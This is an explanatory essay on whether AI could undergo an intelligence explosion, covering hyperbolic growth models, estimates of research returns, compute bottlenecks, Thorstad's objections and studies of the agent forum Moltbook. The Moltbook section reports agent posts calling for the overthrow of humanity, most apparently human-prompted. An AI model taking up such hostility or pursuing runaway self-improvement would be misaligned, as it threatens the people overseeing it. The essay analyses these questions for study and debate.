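Ord thinks a floor is very likely. He points out that the loops range from decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, to months for finding a better way to train models, to seconds for redesigning the software around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes. In the scenario he finds plausible, progress starts out exponential at the speed of human researchers. The growth rate rises while AI shortens the loops, then settles at a much higher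 level, and capability finally flattens out as it nears some limit. A hyperbola fitted while the growth rate was rising would reach infinity on a specific date, even though the rate might stop rising soon after the fit.

### How the choice of measure changes the curve

So far A has been "some measure of capability", and the choice of measure can change the shape of the curve. Ord uses chess as an example. Elo ratings, the standard way to rank players, rise by 400 points each time a player's odds of beating a given opponent increase tenfold. If a chess program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord sees no agreed way to decide which scale is the natural one for intelligence.

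A claim that AI progress is exponential, or faster than exponential, means little unless it specifies the scale used to measure progress. Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line and the A log A curve into an ordinary exponential. It does not remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows past every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. A claim of singular growth therefore depends less on the choice of scale than a claim of exponential growth does.

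The protection fails when one measure can become infinite while another stops at a ceiling. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one of every ten hours of work, and this rate falls by one percentage point a month. After five months the system fails once in 20 hours, and after nine months once in 100. At the end of the tenth month the time between failures is infinite. The time between failures follows a p = 2 hyperbola exactly, which is the textbook case of singular growth, even though the share of hours without a mistake only rose steadily from 90% to 100%.

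Ord sees a similar problem with the time horizon, a popular measure published by METR, an organization that tests AI models. It measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks tested, but a system could achieve this and still learn slowly from new experience or lack the creativity that other work requires.

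Physicists had the same trouble with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of 1916 contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The description also contained an infinity at the centre, which remained when they changed coordinates.

Many of the economics-based models take A to be computational efficiency, the amount of AI work done with a given amount of computing. A blow-up in such a model is a blow-up in the quantity of AI labour. Ord doubts that unlimited AI labour of the present kind would be good at everything, because much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and many tasks can't be checked this way.

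### What a blow-up in a model says about the world

The best-known real test of singular growth was a 1960 forecast of world population, and it ended in November 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 population estimates. They assumed that a larger population grows at a faster percentage rate because people who communicate can cooperate against hazards and shortages. In the terms used above, p was about 2, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026.

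According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and the formula implied that it would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Von Foerster did not expect this, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, and used the equation to draw attention to the problem of population growth. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

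That margin runs until 2032, but the formula already stopped matching the population in the 1990s. Before then it had done remarkably well. In 1987, 27 years after the forecast, Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The world then had about 5 billion people, some 300 million more than the curve predicted. But the percentage growth rate had been falling since the 1960s, when the hyperbola required it to keep rising. The change became visible in the total population only about three decades later.

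Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* re-examined the claim with data up to 2023 and found that population growth became hyperbolic around 1700, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. The hyperbola described population well for nearly three centuries, but it did not predict what happened next.

Sandberg cites two economists who rule out singular models from the start, calling a model of knowledge plausible only if it never produces infinite knowledge in finite time. He replies that a model need not hold forever to be useful. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take as a sign of where the theories stop applying. On this view, one should judge a growth model by how well it fits the finite part of the curve.

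Ord agrees, and adds that growth might follow a hyperbola only briefly yet cover a huge range of capability, because so much of the rise comes near the end. This growth might stop because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, a shortage of training data, or a weakness in the AI that started the process. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such curves into an S-shape well before the singularity, as they typically do in nature. They write that nobody knows when those frictions will set in for AI research done by AI.

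A blow-up in a well-fitting model is therefore evidence that the feedback has been more than proportional over the range of the data. Something outside the model has to slow the growth before the blow-up date, but we cannot tell from the blow-up whether this will happen years or days before that date, or how capable AI will be by then.

### Growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%

Ord uses an example to show that a rising growth rate does not imply a coming singularity. Suppose that a laboratory's measure of AI capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Anyone who thinks in terms of the standard equation will take this as proof that p is above 1 and a singularity is coming.

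If the growth rate in Ord's series continues to rise by ten percentage points a month, capability will be about 310 times its starting level after a year and 81 million times after two, but it will never be infinite. A series with a singularity could grow more slowly at first. A p = 2 hyperbola that also starts with 10% growth in the first month grows by about 11% and 12.5% in the next two. After ten months it has risen only 11-fold, against 67-fold for Ord's series. It then goes to infinity in the eleventh month, when Ord's series slightly more than doubles.

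Jafari and colleagues propose testing for runaway growth by measuring how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slope of that relationship is the exponent p, and they treat a slope above 1 as a warning. Ord accepts such a slope as limited evidence, because whether a process reaches a singularity depends on its entire future path, and the slope can rise or fall later. When the slope is near 1, noise in AI measurements would also obscure the difference between a process that reaches a singularity and one that does not.

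The slope also depends on where the scale has its zero. If a capability starts at 1 and grows exponentially, adding 1 to every score changes the measured slope at the start from 1 to 2, the same as for the hyperbola that blows up. Jafari and colleagues treat adding a constant to every score as harmless, which is true only for the question of whether the true curve reaches infinity. They fix the zero at a reference date, but this is a convention, and another choice would give another slope.

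Ord also suggests watching how the slope changes over time and, above all, how far and how fast generation times are falling. He thinks governments might require leading labs to report those times. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But progress could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up stopped there, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

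## A takeoff driven by AI systems that design their successors

If AI made research ten times faster, the speed-up might stop there or lead to a bigger one, depending on how much better each generation of AI was at building the next. Good took for granted that machines would keep designing better machines. Chalmers broke Good's argument into premises, so that people who reject the conclusion can say which premise they think is false.

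He uses three levels of ability. "AI", in his sense, is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is short:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

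It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allowed for long timescales, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would not want to continue, or would stop others from continuing.

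One of his arguments for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second, he argues that AI will probably come from a method that its makers can improve, as they can most software. People could make those improvements themselves, so the loop appears only in the third premise, where Good's argument about machine designers applies to each new machine in turn.

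The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If each gain is instead half the previous one, a first gain of 10% leads to a total increase of no more than about 21%.

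Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and gave the example of Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person in design ability made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". He added that the thesis needs to hold for only a limited number of generations, and that it could apply to programming ability instead of intelligence as such. Other abilities would then take off only if they rose along with programming ability.

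Current systems offer little support for the thesis. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI agents, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can keep getting better at its tasks while the procedure that improves it stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues call this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the agent's ability to improve also gets better. They find that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

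### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the proportionality thesis into the question of whether an AI's investment in improving itself brings a large enough return to keep the process going. The AI can work on better algorithms, faster computers or more computers, all of which increase the amount of thinking it can do.

He returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, this time using figures from the first man-made one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately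 had reached an average of 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Nearly the same return can therefore produce a manageable process or a disastrous one, depending on the delay.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", the return on reinvestment is below 1 because the easy discoveries are gone and further ones need exponentially more computing. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would achieve only slightly more than a single one. In an "intelligence combustion", the return is just above 1, roughly as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually raises the growth rate, and no single system matters much. In an "intelligence explosion", the return is well above 1 and comes quickly. The argument for this outcome is that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, whereas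 an AI could. Human evolution also does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each increase in intelligence.

Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance when his nuclear pile would sustain a chain reaction. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood thinking machines nearly that well. He proposed that each side of the takeoff debate write down the returns it assumed from investing in greater intelligence, so that historical evidence could rule out some of those assumptions.

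### Three loops with different delays

AI can improve more than software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought. They estimate how likely each loop is to speed up on its own once AI does all the work, and how much it could multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) before reaching physical limits.

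| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | improves algorithms, training data and other software | about 3 months to train a new leading model | 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | designs better chips and ways to make them | many months to change factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | a further million-fold |
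| Chip production | runs the robots that build and operate chip factories | years to build a factory | 80% | a further 100,000-fold |

They expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip engineering, then chip production. Software comes first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. Chip engineering is harder to automate because engineers often learn from a master and their experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production also needs capable robots, which have developed slowly.

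The loops allow three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop and could be the most sudden. An "AI-technology" explosion needs both software and chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three loops. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that progress would accelerate with the first loop alone, 75% with the first two and 90% with all three. These estimates exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower.

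The full-stack figure is so high because robots that can build robots start with a return of about 1. Twice as many robots can build twice as many more, and any improvement in their design pushes the return above 1. So even if the software loop turned out too weak, AI could still take off, but only as fast as factories could be built. A full-stack explosion would also favour countries with a lot of industry, such as China, whereas a software explosion could happen inside an American AI company.

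### The returns ratio

Economists have a standard equation for research in which ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applies it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, and the left-hand side is its percentage growth rate. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that scales that rate. As in the previous section, λ measures the return on extra researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

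For growth to stay steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort, and λ/β is called the returns ratio, r. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, for example, each doubling of effort brings about 1.67 doublings of efficiency. Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort over a long period of steady growth.

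When people do the research, progress slows unless someone keeps hiring more of them, whatever r is. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, as the previous section assumed, every doubling of A also doubles E. If r is above 1, the extra effort more than offsets the growing difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, the extra effort falls short and each doubling takes longer. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially.

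Replacing E with a multiple of A in the equation also gives the exponent p from the previous section, which is 1 + λ − β. Since p − 1 equals β × (r − 1), p is above 1 exactly when r is, provided that ideas get harder to find. A value of r above 1 therefore means that the loop can speed up by itself, but r alone doesn't determine p or how quickly the loop speeds up. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, r is 1.67 and p is 1.2. If λ is 1 and β is 0.6, r is still 1.67 but p is 1.4. To make progress ten times faster, software has to improve 100,000-fold in the first case but only 316-fold in the second, which takes half the time.

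A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out fast progress either, because the number of AI researchers could grow for other reasons, such as the purchase of more computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from an estimate that β is 3.1 for the whole economy, later revised to 2.4. With λ at 1, these values give an r of only about 0.3 or 0.4. The paper still finds that a decade of rapid growth in AI research effort could bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress at the usual rate.

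### Published estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change and measure how much it helps. Epoch AI used the number of tests as a measure of research effort and converted the gains in playing strength into equivalent amounts of extra computing. It estimated an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away, so the result is weak evidence against a software explosion.

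Epoch AI also studied four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), programs that solve logic problems, and programs that find the best plan under constraints. For each, it had only one average growth rate and measured effort by the number of published authors. The median estimates were all above 1, though none was significantly so. The vision and reinforcement learning data also measure how efficiently a system learns, whereas the equation requires a measure of how efficiently it runs.

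Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, give newer figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The figures rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three subfields of AI. Forethought's essay uses an estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that also counts kinds of AI progress other than efficiency.

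| Field | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32, or 0.25 in a replication | – |
| Chess software | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Four other kinds of software | medians above 1 | none significantly above 1 |
| Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | substantial in each |
| AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chips | about 5 | lower if only thinking increases |

Most of the central estimates for software are above 1, but the ranges are wide enough to include both slowing and accelerating progress. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half.

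Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* expects a smaller burst. It gives a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates come from running a simulation many times with values drawn from wide ranges. For example, the full paper assumes that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. The probabilities therefore depend heavily on judgments about which ranges are reasonable.

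All the estimates of r come from research by people, so applying them to AI assumes that adding a copy of an AI researcher is like adding another human researcher. A critic questioned this assumption in an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote. Davidson's co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, whereas a company that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few Avas would be useful, but thought a company staffed entirely by them would be "a literal groupthink factory". If the critic is right, doubling the number of copies adds less than doubling a human team, and r is lower for AI researchers than in the historical estimates.

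Today's loop is weaker than it would be under full automation because AI does only part of the work, so r alone cannot show whether the loop sustains itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply r by two other quantities: how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. The product must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. With full automation and a fixed stock of computers, the two other quantities multiply to 1, so only r matters.

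Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop of AI systems designing their successors would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That gives the loop roughly 60% of the strength it needs, though they also find that it has been getting stronger.

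### Whether computers would hold the loop back

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a software explosion would multiply AI researchers without adding any computers. The outcome depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It uses 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each with estimates of one company's staff numbers, wages, amount of computing and computing prices in one year.

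Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company will use about σ% more computing per employee. A value above 1 means the company can fairly easily replace one with the other. At zero, it needs employees and computing in fixed proportions, so extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

In the first version of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu treated staff and raw computing power as the inputs to research and found a σ of 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. In the second version, they counted computing only through the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and found a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

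The results differ because the price of computing fell while the largest models grew. Each unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting computing for staff. But the cost of a single experiment at the frontier rose faster than wages, and companies spent a shrinking share of their budgets on staff, as one would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments.

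Whitfill and Wu also worked out what an explosion would require for each range of σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed a higher threshold that depends on how much computing contributes to research. If computing's share is a half, for example, r must exceed 2, which is more than the central estimates for AI software. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as research went on. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

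The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong". The one-third figure is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of its research computing and final training runs used 10%. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote that later paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

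A common reply to the worry that limited computing power will slow research is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, note that this has happened before and argue that it could let progress keep accelerating. But the reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow along with the largest models, an algorithm that halves the computing power an experiment needs also lets the company train a model twice as large on the same computers. Frontier experiments then double in size too, and the company can run only as many as before.

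Researchers could avoid this problem by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, although some results may not carry over to frontier models. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it.

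### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the growth would last long enough to produce a singularity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) challenges the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect the rest of the claim to hold.

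One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and only enormous increases in spending kept Moore's law going. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problems themselves are hard, whoever works on them.

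The chip example can also support the other side. Research became eighteen times less productive, so keeping up the pace took about eighteen times the effort, or a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, chip capacity doubled every two years, for a total of more than 21 doublings. That makes r about 5, in line with Forethought's figure for hardware. Ideas can get much harder to find without r falling below 1, because r already accounts for the growing difficulty. The estimate of 5 covers all inputs to chip research, including laboratories and machines, so it would be lower for thinking alone.

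Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long such returns can last. Even a mild decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement, and a process can run into physical limits that don't show in its past growth. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Forethought argues that a lot of room is left, especially in software, but its estimate of a 10 trillion-fold improvement is far outside anything researchers have observed.

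Bottlenecks are another reason for Thorstad's doubts. If a process has ten steps of equal length and nine become instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster. He lists mining, factory construction and energy supply among the steps AI could not make thousands of times faster overnight. These matter most for the two hardware loops. In the software loop, the slow step may be training, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but they don't know how far this can go.

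The limit also rises as AI takes over more of the work. If AI can speed up 99% of a process instead of 90%, the maximum gain increases from tenfold to a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware research in which fast enough automation sets off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. There is no data yet on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein structures. The game ratings are weak evidence because, as Ord's chess example showed, a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The weather forecasting evidence is harder to dismiss. A defender of the software loop can answer that the loop doesn't require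 intelligence to grow in proportion to computing, since more AI researchers of the same ability would also speed up research. This defence gives up some of Good's original claim, which was that machines would design cleverer machines.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could get rapidly better at improving its own algorithms without getting much better at most other work. AI systems can quickly test whether a change to a program makes it faster, but advances in biology may have to wait for slow experiments. Progress could also come in spurts. If AI improves only one of two algorithms that a system needs, the other soon accounts for nearly all the computation. Chalmers had similarly written that an explosion in one ability would spread only to abilities that rise along with it.

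Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example is hard to answer. The example is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that high returns continue through many generations. It also relies on equating intelligence with design ability, yet many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and did not design a computer. Chalmers can avoid this second problem by stating the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then the machine Turing designed would have to be a good designer, and it is not obvious that it could design anything.

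The estimates of r are better evidence than Chalmers had in 2010, though they too come from a limited period in which people did the research. *Rebooting the singularity* responds by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad objects mainly to the claim that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude. If AI compressed three years of progress into one and then ran out of easy improvements, his argument would still hold, but governments would have only a year to adjust to three years of change.

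## A takeoff triggered by AI systems interacting with one another

A group of AI systems could become more capable even if every system in it stayed the same. The loops described so far work by improving software, chips or factories. In a social takeoff, AI systems exchange results, divide work and build on one another's output, and the ability of the whole population can take off without any single system first becoming superintelligent.

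*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this idea precise by defining collective intelligence. A group shows it if the group achieves more than its best member could alone, without anyone having specified in advance how the members should interact. A million agents that never read one another's output don't qualify.

Even a group that qualifies might not take off. If ten agents together solve twice as many problems as the best of them does alone, and the ratio is still two a year later, the group has made a single gain. A takeoff requires that the group's results make the group better at getting further results, and that these gains not dwindle from one round to the next.

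### The case for a social explosion

The best-known recent statement of the idea is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026), by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all belong to a research team at Google. They reject the picture of a single mind that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence, calling it "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

They write that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. They consider the system more intelligent than the scribe. They call each of these steps an intelligence explosion, meaning the appearance of a new social unit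 of thought. They see language models, which learn from the written record of human communication, as the next step.

Their second argument concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two of the three also co-wrote a related study, which found that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contains something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and check one another. From experiments that prompted and amplified this pattern, the researchers concluded that it helps cause the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate, but they became more conversational under training that rewarded only correct answers.

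The third argument is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent with a hard problem can start copies of itself, give each a part of the work and combine the results. Evans and colleagues imagine copies that form their own groups whenever they get stuck and dissolve them when the problem is solved. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, so that intelligence grows "like a city". They therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. These institutions would have defined roles, like those of judge and jury in a courtroom.

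Only the debate finding is experimental evidence, and it is about conversations inside one model. It shows that a model can become more accurate by arguing with itself, but not that separate systems gain from arguing with one another or that the gains grow over time. The history is an analogy. Social organization clearly multiplied what people could do, but the members of a human group have led different lives, whereas copies of one model have had the same training. Even if past explosions were social, a single system could still cause the next one. Forking is a real technique, but the nested societies of agents are so far a thought experiment.

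The paper ends by claiming that "the intelligence explosion is already here". As examples, it lists the debates inside reasoning models, teams of people and AI, agents that fork and collaborate, and the constitutional questions these raise, but it gives no growth rate for any of them. The claim is at least arguable if an intelligence explosion means a new social unit of thought, but none of the examples shows an explosion in Good's sense.

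### What groups gain and lose by interacting

Specialized agents each need to master only part of a job. They can check one another's work, and when one of them finds a better method, the rest can adopt it immediately, without practice. A shared memory lets every agent start from what the others have found, including which attempts failed.

FormaTheoria, a system built mainly at Tsinghua University, uses most of these mechanisms to turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Han (韩) (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes how the system logs failed routes to avoid repeating them and runs independent tasks in parallel. If several tasks depend on the same preliminary result, it works that result out only once. It makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time to avoid conflicts. This arrangement was 4.2 times as fast as working without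 parallel tasks.

Changes that have to go through one at a time are a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, so adding agents eventually stops helping. Communication also takes work. If every agent reads everything the others write, a group ten times as large has about a hundred times as much reading to do.

When AI agents make the same mistakes, checking one another's answers can lose its benefit. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five run the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single agent, while using five times the computation. The critic who feared that a company full of Avas would be a groupthink factory had this problem in mind. Imitation can make it worse,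 because agents can copy a bad method as quickly as a good one.

### Moltbook

These mechanisms had a public trial in late January 2026, when the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Schlicht built it with his own agent so that bots could spend their spare time "with their own kind". Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. Within days, posts discussed the agents' consciousness, announced a religion called Crustafarianism and called for the overthrow of humanity.

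Elon Musk described Moltbook, a social network where AI agents talk to one another, as "Just the very early stages of the singularity" on Saturday, January 31. A day earlier he had answered "Yeah" to a post that read "We're in the singularity", as Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. But he doubted that a coordinated "skynet" was forming. He said people were certainly getting "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale", and later called the site a "dumpster fire".

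#### How much of it was human

The site's population was much smaller than it looked. By February 5 it had more than 1.6 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. A Wiz researcher told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. The researcher also found that anyone with some technical skill could pose as any agent on the site.

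Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence from the timing of 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments made by 55,932 agents over two weeks. OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, so an agent should post at fairly regular intervals unless a person prompts it. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to count as autonomous, 54.8% were irregular enough to count as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made the site famous, including consciousness, the religion and hostility to humans. None came from a clearly autonomous account. One theme, the agents' habit of writing about "my human", echoed the platform's instructions.

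The 54.8% figure is shaky because scripts can also post irregularly. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running after 40 days. Of these, 99 posted irregularly, which the paper interprets as a sign of automated scripts that work in bursts. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. But Li's paper says in one place that human-run accounts returned first, and in another that the automatic ones did.

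Li also cites evidence of human involvement that doesn't depend on timing. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Four accounts also produced about a third of all comments in the early data, almost all on a single day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

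#### Whether the agents talked to one another

A group can't build on its members' ideas if nobody replies to them. Three studies measured how deep the site's conversations went at different points in its history: *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), a study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026).

| Study | Period | Active agents | Posts | Comments | Depth of conversation |
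|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | first 3.5 days | 6,159 | 13,875 | 115,031 | 93.5% of comments got no reply |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days, to March 9 | about 121,000 | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | in 85.6% of threads, no comment got a reply |
| De Marzo and colleagues | eight months, to October 6 | about 185,000 | 4.2 million | 19.6 million | in threads of 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain was typically three comments |

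The last result looks better mainly because it leaves out small threads. Only 13.2% of the larger threads were completely flat, but even in the larger threads, more comments made a discussion wider and hardly any deeper. Most agents replied to the original post rather than to one another.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads. When one agent responded to another, the other responded in return in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. First comments typically arrived within 55 seconds, and an automatic classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered.

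De Marzo and colleagues emphasize Moltbook's similarities to human forums. A few posts attract most of the discussion, and interest in a post fades with age at about the same rate as on Twitter. Holtz warns that such large-scale patterns also appear in networks that are not meaningfully social, so they are weak evidence of an exchange of ideas. Moltbook's weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 around the launch, then fell more than tenfold.

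#### Whether the agents learned from one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for mutual adaptation in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. They divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and identified the highest- and lowest-voted posts in each. If agents learned from feedback, their next ten posts should have moved closer in meaning to the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones. The posts shifted in that direction no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

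In a second test, the researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than chance would predict. These tests measure what agents write about and how they phrase it, so they could miss a useful programming trick that an agent had picked up.

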